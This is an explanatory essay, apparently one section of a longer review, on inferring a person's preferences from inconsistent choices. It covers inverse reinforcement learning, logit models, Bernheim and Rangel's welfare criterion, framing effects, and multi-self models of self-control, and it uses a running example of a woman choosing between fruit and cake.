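Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the AI counterpart of this work, means inferring a reward function from someone's actions, often so that a machine can pursue the same goals. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, which they derived without starting from shocks.

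Ziebart's method starts from features, which are measurable things a person might care about, such as a driver's miles on motorways or number of left turns. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and many policies would match the average of each feature over a driver's trips. The method picks the most random of these policies, as measured by entropy, on the grounds that any other would assume something the data do not support. Solving for this policy gives each feature a weight, and the weights define a reward function. The resulting policy is the logit rule, with values from the soft Bellman equation.

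The two methods also give the same estimates if both treat the reward as a weighted sum of the same features. An economist adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Rawat and Rust show that this process stops exactly when the model's average features match the person's, which is the condition Ziebart imposed at the start.

Ana's choices a day ahead show how random shocks to utility and a reward for entropy can produce the same choice probabilities. She takes fruit nine times in ten. If we set σ to 1 and the utility of cake to 0, the utility of fruit is log 9, or 2.20. When she takes fruit, its shock averages only 0.11, because she would usually take it anyway. When she takes cake, its shock averages 2.30, because cake needs a large shock to overcome fruit's higher utility. The shock to whatever she takes therefore averages 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about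 0.33, which is also the entropy of a 90/10 split. So if we remove the shocks and reward her for the entropy of her policy instead, her choice probabilities stay the same.

The interpretations are very different, though. To an economist, Ana takes the best option every time, and her choices look random only because we can't see everything she sees, perhaps that the fruit was bruised that day. In IRL, the randomness belongs to her policy, as if she preferred to mix. Rawat and Rust, who write from the economists' side, find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible reason, from Matějka and McKay (2015), which is that entropy can represent the effort of finding out about the options. Economists have also studied people who maximise expected utility plus a second function of their choice probabilities. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed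 Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that such a person can equally be described as someone who is unsure of their own utility and cautious about it.

The randomness can also be interpreted as error. Ramachandran and Amir took this view in 2007 in Bayesian IRL, which starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it as the person acts. They also used the logit form, but calculated the value of each action as if all later choices would be perfect.

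Which interpretation is right determines whether Ana is better off choosing for herself or always getting fruit. If the shocks are things she knows and we don't, letting her choose is worth 2.30 on average and always giving her fruit is worth 2.20. If they are errors, letting her choose is worth only 0.9 × 2.20, or 1.98, so she would be better off if we always gave her fruit. Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which policy is better for her.

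### An early method for inconsistent behaviour

The idea that inconsistency is deviation from a true utility function appeared early in AI. In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) worked with influence diagrams, which chart a person's decisions, the uncertain events around them and the outcomes the person cares about. Researchers already had several ways to learn the probabilities in these diagrams from data, but they had paid much less attention to learning the utilities. The standard methods for learning utilities assumed that one utility function could explain everything the person did.

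*Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project that Nielsen supervised, explains how a method of this kind turns each observed decision into an inequality: the expected utility of what the person did is at least as high as that of the alternatives. If someone takes an umbrella on one cloudy morning and leaves it at home on another just like it, and their preferences haven't changed, both inequalities can hold only if the two actions have equal expected utility. With enough conflicts like this, the only utility function left may be a trivial one that rates everything the same and so fits any behaviour.

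Nielsen and Jensen dropped the requirement that the utility function explain every choice, and treated the exceptions as random deviations. They proposed one algorithm that learns from a batch of observations and another that adapts as new observations arrive, which suits a person whose preferences change over time. In their experiments, the algorithms converged towards the true utility function even with very few observations. But this test requires knowing the true function beforehand, so it doesn't show whether real people's deviations are random.

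In 1984, the decision analysis paper *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* used the logit form to estimate the preferences of a decision maker whose choices contradict each other, even in cycles. This was before the work of Nielsen and Jensen, whom LessWrong's *Utility extraction*, a wiki page about giving AI systems human preferences, credits with the first algorithms that could take inconsistent behaviour into account.

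### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), the largest published application of IRL, used about 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about besides speed when they choose routes. Each of the roughly 200 million states worldwide is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn. The largest reward function has 360 million parameters, including one for every connection in the road network. Before fitting it, the researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long.

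They then checked how often the best route under each reward function exactly matched the route a person had taken. These are the results for nine test cities, with the best-performing version of each method:

| Method | Assumption about travellers | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Care only about time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | Also dislike U-turns, unpaved roads and so on | 42.7% | 44.8% |
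| Maximum margin planning | Always take the best route | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian IRL | Choose noisily, judging each turn by the best route after it | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Choose noisily, counting every route after each turn | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Google's hybrid | Count every route for a limited number of steps, then only the best one | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, the hybrid exactly matched 49.6 percent of drivers' routes, compared with 42.8 percent for the hand-tuned penalties. Most of the gain came from learning the rewards from data. Allowing for noise added another one or two percentage points for drivers and about three for two-wheelers, and the type of noise made little difference. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the hybrid did best because people consider many routes nearby and simplify further away. However, the hybrid beat maximum entropy IRL by only 0.2 percentage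 points for drivers, and Barnes and colleagues used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122).

An exact match tests prediction, and a parameter can improve predictions without describing anything people want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm learned a large reward for the gated stretch. That reward corrected a mistake in the map and is weak evidence that drivers like gated roads. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards will not reflect users' true preferences, even after careful filtering.

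The app's suggestions may also have framed the choices in the data, since all the trips come from people who had its navigation running, and some of them were presumably following its suggested route. The rewards also describe groups rather than individuals. The researchers fitted one reward function for everyone in each region and found that it predicted less well elsewhere. They leave personal reward functions to future work.

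### Ana's choices as noise

Suppose we treat Ana's 20 choices, 12 of fruit and 8 of cake, as noisy signs of one fixed preference. The odds of her choosing fruit are 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are 0.41. With σ set to 1, we estimate that she gets 0.41 more utility from fruit than from cake. Like the closest ranking, this estimate depends on which occasions we sampled. With 30 on-the-spot choices instead of 10, cake would lead by 22 to 18 and the estimate would be −0.20.

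More data of the same kind would only make us more confident. With 20 choices, the standard error is 0.46, so a careful analyst would not claim to know which she prefers. With 2,000 choices, half of them made a day ahead, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the data would seem to show conclusively that she prefers fruit. But if three-quarters of the 2,000 choices were made on the spot, the same analysis would seem to show conclusively that she prefers cake.

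The logit rule assumes that shocks are unrelated to the occasion, but Ana's deviations depend on when she chooses. The pooled estimate implies that she takes fruit 60 percent of the time, whether she chooses a day ahead or on the spot. She actually takes it 90 percent of the time when she chooses a day ahead and 30 percent when she chooses on the spot. Even 20 choices are enough to make us suspicious. If her 12 fruit choices had fallen at random among the 20 occasions, the ten advance choices would have included 9 or more of them only about 1 percent of the time.

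We can run that check only because we know when she made each choice. We could not have noticed a problem from the totals alone (12 fruits and 8 cakes), because the logit rule can fit any split between two options perfectly.

Once we know that timing matters, the usual remedy is to include it in the state, so that Ana's utilities can differ between the two situations. The estimated utility difference in favour of fruit is then 2.20 when she chooses a day ahead and −0.85 when she chooses on the spot, and the model matches her choice frequencies exactly. This leaves us with two utility functions, one ranking fruit above cake and the other ranking cake above fruit. We could average them, which would put fruit ahead by about 0.7, but nothing in the logit rule justifies weighting them equally.

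## What can be concluded without overruling any choice?

Closest rankings and logit estimates both treat some of a person's choices as mistakes or noise. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is better for someone without overruling any of their choices. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x when y is available and sometimes chooses y when x is available, the pair stays unranked.

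Ana has chosen fruit over cake and cake over fruit, so this rule ranks neither snack above the other. We can't conclude that she would be better off if we always gave her fruit or always gave her cake.

### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel call their ranking the unambiguous choice relation. The person in the swaps example took tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, and took coffee when all three were on offer. Under this relation, coffee ranks above water because the person never took water when coffee was available. Water ranks above tea because they never took tea when water was available. Tea and coffee are unranked because the person took tea when offered only those two, but coffee when water was also on offer.

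The relation ranks coffee above water and water above tea, but not coffee above tea, so it is not transitive. It still singles out coffee when all three drinks are on offer, because coffee is the only one with nothing ranked above it. The swaps preference, by contrast, put tea first.

Although the relation can fail to be transitive, it can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, and we offered the person all three. They couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But they have to choose something, so there can be no such cycle. The same argument works for cycles of any length. It assumes that we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. If we had seen the drinker choose only from pairs, the relation would have put tea above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea.

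The unambiguous choice relation puts x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) shows that it is the only ranking without cycles that includes all these comparisons and never puts another option on a menu above the one the person chose from it. A ranking that also put some further x above y would break the last condition, because the person chose y from some menu containing x.

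We can't always rank two options without overruling a choice. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets who would sell them for $50 in some frames but hold out for as much as $60 in others. We can conclude only that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. He is better off selling at $65 and worse off selling at $45, but we can't tell whether he is better off selling at $55.

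A single exception also removes a ranking from the relation, even if it was a slip. Once we have ranked a pair, more data can only take the ranking away. If someone who prefers fruit picks cake by accident once in 100 times, there is a 37 percent chance that "fruit above cake" still holds after 100 choices, and less than a 1 percent chance that it holds after 500. With the logit rule, the same extra data would make us surer that they prefer fruit. Ana's ten advance choices don't rank fruit above cake even on their own, because one was for cake.

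To use the relation, we must also decide which features belong to an option and which to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else chose. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. But we cannot give Ana "cake that Ana chose on the spot" if we are choosing for her, so if we described her options that way, we could not use her choices to decide what to give her. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choosing as part of the frame. Hunger at the time of eating is different because it affects what eating the cake is like. But Ana will be just as hungry on Tuesday whether she chooses Tuesday's snack on Monday or at the last minute.

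### How often is there a clear best option?

A rule this strict might leave almost everything unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, checked this with two existing datasets. In one, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. Each student chose from every possible menu within two sets of four plans, making 22 choices in all. The other dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin found revealed preference cycles in 53 percent of the students and all of the shoppers, and applied the relation to these people.

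| | Students with cycles | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that the relation ranks | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options per menu with nothing ranked above them | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Share of people for whom the relation itself has a cycle | 0% | 19% |

The students' menus had about 2.5 options on average, so the relation usually narrowed each menu to one option. A shopper's menu on a given occasion was every bundle they bought at some point and could have afforded on that occasion. The relation had cycles for some shoppers because nobody observed them choosing from every possible menu. A more cautious relation, Nishimura's transitive core, keeps a ranking of x above y only if it is transitive with all other revealed rankings of x or y. It had no cycles for anyone, but left the shoppers with an average of 1.60 bundles.

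These figures are encouraging, but both datasets make the task easier than it would be for Ana. Each pair of payment plans appeared together on only four menus, so the students had few chances to contradict themselves. In the grocery data, many of the rankings probably reflect changes in spending, because buying the cheaper of two bundles doesn't contradict an earlier choice of the more expensive one if the shopper can no longer afford it. Neither dataset was designed to compare choices across frames, such as choices made in advance and choices made on the spot.

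### Discarding mistakes

If we have grounds to ignore some choices, fewer contradictions remain and we can rank more options. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by applying the relation only to choices that deserve weight in judging what is good for the person. But we can't define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, because we are excluding mistakes in order to find those preferences.

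Bernheim looks instead for evidence that the person misunderstood the options. He defines a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information they have, and if they would choose differently from the same menu once they understood it correctly. For example, an American visitor to Britain might look only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. The visitor would presumably be grateful to anyone who pulled them out of the way of a bus.

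We can often discard a mistaken choice without knowing exactly what went wrong. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but later misremembers what is in the yellow box and chooses it. If we know that she has forgotten, and that she takes the red box when she can look inside again, we can discard her first choice without finding out that she was expecting bananas. If she only opened the yellow box and said she wished she had picked the other one, we couldn't discard it, because she may have remembered the pears correctly and changed her mind.

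Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used this approach in 2015 to evaluate a course in financial education. For example, an investment of $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days pays the same amount, to the nearest dollar, as a promise of $24 in 15 days. Suppose a man would pay up to $15 for the first and $20 for the second. The description affects his choices, but we can't tell from them which valuation is wrong. If he then fails a test on compound interest, we have a reason to discard the $15 and keep the $20. He would turn down the first investment at a price of $16, although it is worth $20 to him, and so miss a gain of $4.

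By this measure, the course did not make people better off overall. It taught them about compound interest and shifted their valuations in the direction that usually corrects the error. But the shift came from the motivational parts of the course rather than the explanations, so people changed their valuations indiscriminately.

The test stops working when people understand their options and still choose differently in different frames. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers buy less when the price on the shelf includes sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. Their analysis assumed that shoppers make mistakes when the label leaves out the tax. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their own survey knew about the tax. Shoppers may forget it at the shelf, which would count as a misunderstanding, but he thinks this needs evidence. A label that includes the tax might instead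 make shoppers think about handing money to the government and change their view of whether the purchase is worth it, in which case neither choice is misinformed.

Ana's choices raise the same problem. If she once ordered cake in advance by clicking the wrong line of an online menu, we can discard that order. But she knows what fruit and cake are like, and nothing suggests that she misunderstands them when she chooses on the spot. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would discard the on-the-spot choices, because distance protects us from lapses of self-control, while others would discard the advance ones, because we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. They argue that choices alone can't settle this. Asking Ana when she would rather choose wouldn't help, since Bernheim regards her answer as another choice between the same snacks, made in a third frame.

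### Modelling the distortion

Rubinstein and Salant (2009), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, assume more. They suppose that the person has one underlying ranking and that circumstances distort it. They specify how the distortion works, and therefore which rankings a person with a given underlying ranking could display. Any underlying ranking that could have produced all the displayed ones is a candidate for what the person wants. If there are no candidates, they reject the assumed distortion.

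In one of their examples, a person chooses from menus in alphabetical order. Suppose the options are apples, bananas and cherries. On Mondays the person's choices fit the ranking cherries, apples, bananas. On Fridays they fit apples, cherries, bananas. The unambiguous choice relation puts bananas last but does not rank apples against cherries.

Now suppose the person is satisficing, so they go down the menu and take the first option that is good enough. If nothing is good enough, they take the best of what they saw. On Mondays they pass over apples and bananas to take cherries, so neither apples nor bananas are good enough that day. Cherries are either good enough or the best of a menu where nothing is, and either way they rank above apples. When the Monday menu has only apples and bananas, the person takes apples, so apples rank above bananas. The underlying ranking must be cherries, apples,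 bananas. On Fridays the person is less demanding and takes the apples because they come first.

A model can even reverse a ranking on which all the data agree. Suppose someone ranks four options as (c, b, a, d) on one occasion and as (d, b, a, c) on another. Both answers put b above a, so the unambiguous choice relation does too. Rubinstein and Salant consider a person who, whenever they reverse two options that are far apart in their underlying ranking, also reverses everything in between. The first answer can't be this person's underlying ranking. If it were, the second answer would reverse c and a, and because b lies between them, it would also have to put a above b, which it doesn't. Only two of the possible rankings pass this check, (c, a, b, d) and (d, a, b, c), and both put a above b.

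This example shows that agreement across frames does not prove a preference if the frames could all distort it in the same direction. But the conclusion depends entirely on an unusual assumption about how people make mistakes, and two answers are very little evidence for it.

### People whose choices don't change

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume less about the distortion and use people who are unaffected by it. They studied a large American health-care and insurance firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, 49.1 percent of new employees signed up, and afterwards 85.9 percent stayed in.

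Each employee faced only one of the two defaults, so we can't see directly whose choice depended on it. Suppose that no one who would sign up on their own would opt out if enrolled automatically. Then the 49.1 percent who signed up would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment, and the 14.1 percent who opted out would not have signed up on their own. If the employees hired before and after the change were alike, 63.2 percent would have made the same choice under either default. Of these, 49.1/63.2, or 77.7 percent, chose to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck treat these employees' consistent choices as their preferences. They acknowledge that this would be wrong if some other bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, kept people out of the plan under both defaults.

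The other 36.8 percent went along with whatever the default was, so their choices don't show what they prefer. To estimate the preferences of the whole workforce, Goldin and Reck need a selection assumption about how the people swayed by the default differ from the rest.

| Assumption about employees swayed by the default | Share of them who prefer to be in the plan | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
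| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as the rest | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each of those groups, they are the people with least at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The data count against the simplest assumption, that employees swayed by the default have the same preferences as those unaffected by it. In groups where more people were unaffected, a larger share of those people preferred to be in the plan. The last assumption is also plausible, since someone who cares a lot about the outcome is more likely to fill in the form. Compared with matching on pay, age, sex and race, it lowers the estimate for swayed employees by about 15 points, but the estimate for the whole workforce by only about 6. A majority prefers to be in the plan under all three stronger assumptions.

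This works better for a pension policy than for an individual. Ana's choice changes with the frame. If most people who choose the same snack at both times choose fruit, guessing that she prefers fruit too means assuming that she wants what they want, even though she differs from them in the behaviour we are trying to interpret. Bernheim also questions whether people like her have a single preference to estimate.

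### Is a model of the distortion necessary?

In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for basing welfare judgments on a model of how people choose, though they recognise that this has its own problems. Like Rubinstein and Salant, they worry that the unambiguous choice relation could leave too many options unranked. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, Rees-Jones (2024) describes a growing body of work that models both what is good for people and what leads them to choose unwisely.

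A model is most convincing when we know the right answer. Kőszegi and Rabin showed in 2008 how to detect the gambler's fallacy in someone who bets on a fair coin. If he will pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads, and doesn't care which side comes up except for the money, we can work out both his mistaken beliefs and his attitude to risk from his bets. Bernheim accepts this example but thinks we don't need the model. We could give the coin's sides new names before every toss, such as "cats" and "dogs", without telling the man which is which. He could no longer think that tails was due, so we could keep these bets and discard the original ones.

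Bernheim's main objection to models is that we can know exactly how a person chooses and still disagree about what they want. Suppose someone gives every option two scores, rules out those that fall below a threshold on the first, and takes whichever of the rest does best on the second. If the first score measures how much they like an option and the second how eye-catching it is, they take the most eye-catching option that is good enough. If the scores are the other way round, they take their favourite among the options they notice. Both descriptions predict the same choices but differ on which option is better for the person. It is also possible that both scores measure things the person wants.

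He also doubts that data will eliminate the wrong models. Several models often fit the same choices, and when one fails in a new setting, its supporters can adjust it or say that something else also influenced the choices there.

In earlier work, Rubinstein and Salant objected that the unambiguous choice relation gives the wrong answer when people choose from lists and favour the options near the top. Bernheim replies that they should have discarded the mistakes first. If we have evidence that people overlook the lower items, we can set those choices aside and use choices from pairs, or from options scattered across a screen. This assumes that we can find a setting without the distortion. If there isn't one, Bernheim is suspicious of the supposed preference. He imagines an economist who says that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but habit always stops him. If no setting would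 ever break the habit, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the man would be better off with salad.

The two approaches therefore disagree most when every available choice might be distorted, and Ana's case is close to this. We could assume that having food in front of her distorts her choices and conclude that she prefers fruit, or assume that she overthinks when she chooses a day ahead and conclude that she prefers cake. Both models can match her choice frequencies exactly, and so can the logit model with a separate utility function for each occasion, in which neither function is a distortion of the other.

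## Can several selves be separated using choices alone?

We can match Ana's choices by giving her two utility functions, one for choices made a day ahead and one for choices made on the spot. Some economic theories attribute two such functions to selves that take turns controlling the person, and others to a far-sighted self and an impulsive self that are present at the same time. All of these theories can explain why someone plans to eat fruit and then takes cake, so economists need other data to tell them apart. The most useful data show whether people restrict their own later choices, for example by asking a shop to deliver only fruit.

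### Selves that take turns

Standard economic models reduce the value of a reward by the same proportion for every period of delay, so a plan never changes merely because time passes. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied people who also give extra weight to the present. At time t, such a person maximises

u(cₜ) + β [δ u(cₜ₊₁) + δ² u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where u(cₜ) is the utility of what they consume at time t, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and they call the extra weight on the present "present bias".

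Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, the values Laibson used for one of his graphs. Suppose also that cake gives 10 units of utility when eaten, while fruit gives 6 when eaten and another 6 the next day, through better health. A day ahead, the cake is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10, or 5.94, and the fruit is worth 3.56 + 3.53, or 7.09, so the person plans to eat fruit. When the time comes, the cake is worth 10 and the fruit is worth 6 + 3.56, or 9.56, so the person takes the cake. If β were 1, they would choose the fruit both times.

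Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) describe a pattern of choices that indicates present bias without the need to wait for a reversal. A person chooses 1 unit now over 2 units next period, but prefers 2 units two periods from now to 1 unit next period.

Laibson treats the person as a sequence of selves, each in control for one period and each aware that the next will want something different. The current self may therefore try to limit what later selves can do. Laibson suggests that people use assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, to stop themselves from spending their savings. Such assets made up more than two-thirds of American households' domestic assets at the end of 1994. But people also buy houses to live in, so we can't infer from this figure how much they want to restrain themselves.

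### A planner and a doer

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought that changing tastes were only part of the problem, because a person can also be in conflict at a single moment. Their model has one "planner", who cares about the person's whole life, and a separate "doer" for each period, who cares only about satisfaction in that period. The doer controls consumption, so the planner has to influence or restrict the doer, much as a company manages its employees. The model could explain why Christmas clubs were popular even though these savings accounts locked money away until December and for many years paid no interest. A published version followed in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the model in its account of Thaler's Nobel prize-winning work in economics.

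In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) model a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, and cite brain scans as support for there being two systems. The selves agree about how good each outcome is today, but the short-run selves ignore the future. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but this self-control reduces today's benefit. The model predicts the person's choices by solving a single maximisation problem, in which the long-run self adds up all present and future benefits and subtracts the losses from self-control.

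To apply this to the two snacks, we can ignore ordinary discounting and suppose that self-control lowers an option's value by 0.6 for each unit of immediate pleasure given up. The long-run self values the fruit at 12 and the cake at 10. Choosing the fruit on the spot means giving up 4 units of immediate pleasure, which lowers its value by 2.4 to 9.6, so the person takes the cake. A day ahead, choosing the fruit gives up no immediate pleasure, so its value barely falls and the person chooses it. The model therefore predicts the same reversal as Laibson's.

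The two models can predict different choices when we add a third option. Fudenberg and Levine argue that self-control may get harder the more of it a person needs. Suppose self-control reduces an option's value by 0.1 times the square of the immediate pleasure given up. With only fruit and cake available, the fruit is worth 12 − 1.6, or 10.4, and the cake is worth 10, so the person chooses the fruit. Now add a sundae that gives 14 units of immediate pleasure but makes the person ill, for a total value of 5. Having to resist the sundae lowers the fruit's value to 5.6 and the cake's to 8.4, so the person chooses the cake. In Laibson's model, adding an option that nobody chooses can't change a simple choice between snacks.

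The predictions of the dual-self model also depend on how long a "period" lasts. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledge that the standard version is too sensitive to the timing of decisions. If short-run selves care only about the current period, cake that arrives ten minutes from now is tempting when periods last an hour but not when they last a minute. The problem disappears if the short-run selves care a little about the future.

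### Choosing between menus

If someone chooses fruit over cake, we can't tell from that choice whether they found the cake hard to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, address this by looking at how people rank menus before choosing from them. Someone who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best option, so they don't mind if we add cake to a menu of fruit. Someone who prefers the fruit-only menu is tempted by the cake. If they also prefer a menu with both to one with only cake, Gul and Pesendorfer infer that they expect to resist.

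In their model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum is over all the options in A. The commitment utility u is the value of an option when there are no others. The temptation utility v measures how tempting it is. The person takes the option with the highest u + v, and pays a cost if it is less tempting than something else on the menu.

Suppose u is 5 for fruit and 2 for cake, while v is 0 for fruit and 2 for cake. The fruit-only menu is worth 5 and the cake-only menu is worth 2. From a menu with both, the person takes the fruit because 5 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value from 5 to 3. This person takes fruit every time, whether choosing in advance or on the spot, and would pass every consistency test in choices between snacks. Only their choices between menus reveal that having cake available bothers them. If v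 were 4 for cake, they would take the cake, and having both options would be no better than having cake alone.

The model assumes set betweenness, meaning that if a person likes one menu at least as much as another, the two menus combined rank somewhere between them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, someone might resist biscuits alone or crisps alone but find a table with both worse than a table with either.

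Even if the assumption holds, a person with no self-control could rank the menus the same way. Suppose someone expects to give in to the cake on two days out of three and to feel no temptation on the third. To them, a menu with both snacks is worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2, which is also 3. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) cites a proof by Dekel and Lipman that every menu ranking that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can also be explained this way.

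Toussaert tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 120 people at New York University. Everyone wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. They then spent about 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second and reporting it when prompted, earning $2 for each of five correct answers. Anyone who read the winning story during the task lost the payment for one of the prompts. Before starting, people ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, or choosing during the task whether to read it.

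| Ranking | Possible reason | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| No access, then choice, then guaranteed access | Resisting is costly, or they are unsure whether they will resist | 35.8% |
| Choice first | They want to keep their options open | 34.2% |
| No access and choice tied, then guaranteed access | They aren't tempted, or don't expect to be | 9.2% |
| No access, then guaranteed access, then choice | They would feel guilty about giving in | 6.7% |
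| No access, then choice and guaranteed access tied | They expect to give in | 2.5% |

Standard models of present bias predict the pattern in the last row for people who foresee their own behaviour. The share in the first row falls from 36 to 23 percent if we count only people who backed up their ranking by agreeing to give up money or time.

Toussaert gave many people the choice regardless of what they had asked for, to see what they did. Only one person in the first row read the story, compared with more than 20 percent of the others. Nearly everyone in that row had also predicted that they would resist. This suggests that they wanted to avoid the effort of resisting rather than the risk of giving in. But Toussaert needed their predictions and later behaviour to show this, since their menu rankings were compatible with both explanations.

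### Who wants to commit?

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a field experiment that closely resembles Ana's case. They offered free grocery deliveries to 389 customers of two shops in poor parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them about the experiment. Each customer filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the person delivering the basket unexpectedly offered them up to four exchanges. Since every food on offer had also been on the original list, an exchange contradicted the customer's earlier choice.

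When customers had no option to commit, 46 percent exchanged at least one item. Their new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. Sadoff and colleagues also fitted a logit model to the choices and rejected the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same and the exchanges were just noise. The pattern was the same in Chicago, where all the fruits and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, and in Los Angeles, where most foods of both kinds were perishable. This makes it less likely that spoiled produce explains the Chicago results.

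Before a later delivery, customers could commit to their basket by asking not to be offered exchanges, and 53 percent did so. Those who had made exchanges before were less likely to commit (44 percent) than those who had kept their original basket (60 percent). The opposite should hold if people commit because they know they will be tempted. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the biggest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Offering commitment had no statistically detectable effect on what people ended up with.

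People may also commit for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 participants, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took up the first kind also took up the second, and there was little connection between taking up a contract and being inconsistent over time. Commitments can also backfire. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings account for people on low incomes, who chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Fifty-five percent of them broke the plan and lost money.

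### How many selves are needed?

Each of these models makes assumptions about what the selves want and how they interact. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) drops such assumptions and allows a person to have several rankings and to use a different one for each menu. A set of rankings explains the person's choices if every choice is the top available option in at least one of them.

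One of their examples is a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking fits, but these two do:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

Suppose a diner chooses steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs, but chicken when there are no frog's legs. We could explain this by saying the diner has two selves. One ranks steak first, chicken second and frog's legs last, and the other has the reverse ranking. The first self explains the choice of steak, and the second explains the choice of chicken. These two rankings would also have fitted whatever the diner chose between frog's legs and either of the other dishes. So the diner's choices from these menus can't refute the claim that they have two selves.

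Kalai and colleagues prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. They pick any option b that the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, they construct a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person chooses b, at least one option is missing from the menu, and a ranking that puts a missing option first explains the choice because b comes next.

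Two rankings can't explain everything. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. If two rankings explained someone's choices from every menu that can be drawn from 20 options, that would be a real discovery, though there are more than a million such menus. Finding the smallest number of rankings is also difficult. *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) shows that even checking whether two are enough is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for all large datasets.

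The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices may not be the number of selves. The second ranking above describes someone who loves frog's legs, but we use it only when frog's legs aren't on the menu. A simpler explanation is that the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, and orders steak only from a good kitchen. Kalai and colleagues also consider a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 16 slices, we would need four rankings to explain the guest's choices, although the guest only wants a big slice without looking greedy.

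In other theories, the selves combine their utilities in every decision instead of taking turns. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that such a theory typically has no testable implications unless we limit the number of selves, even if we know how the selves combine their preferences. They measure irrationality by counting how often a person's choices depend on options the person doesn't take, as the diner's do. The more selves we allow, the more of these violations the theory is guaranteed to explain. In the 2012 version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, they add an assumption about how the utilities combine and find that at most five "reasons" are generally needed for every "mistake". To test a theory of inner conflict, a researcher therefore has to fix the number of selves before looking at the choices.

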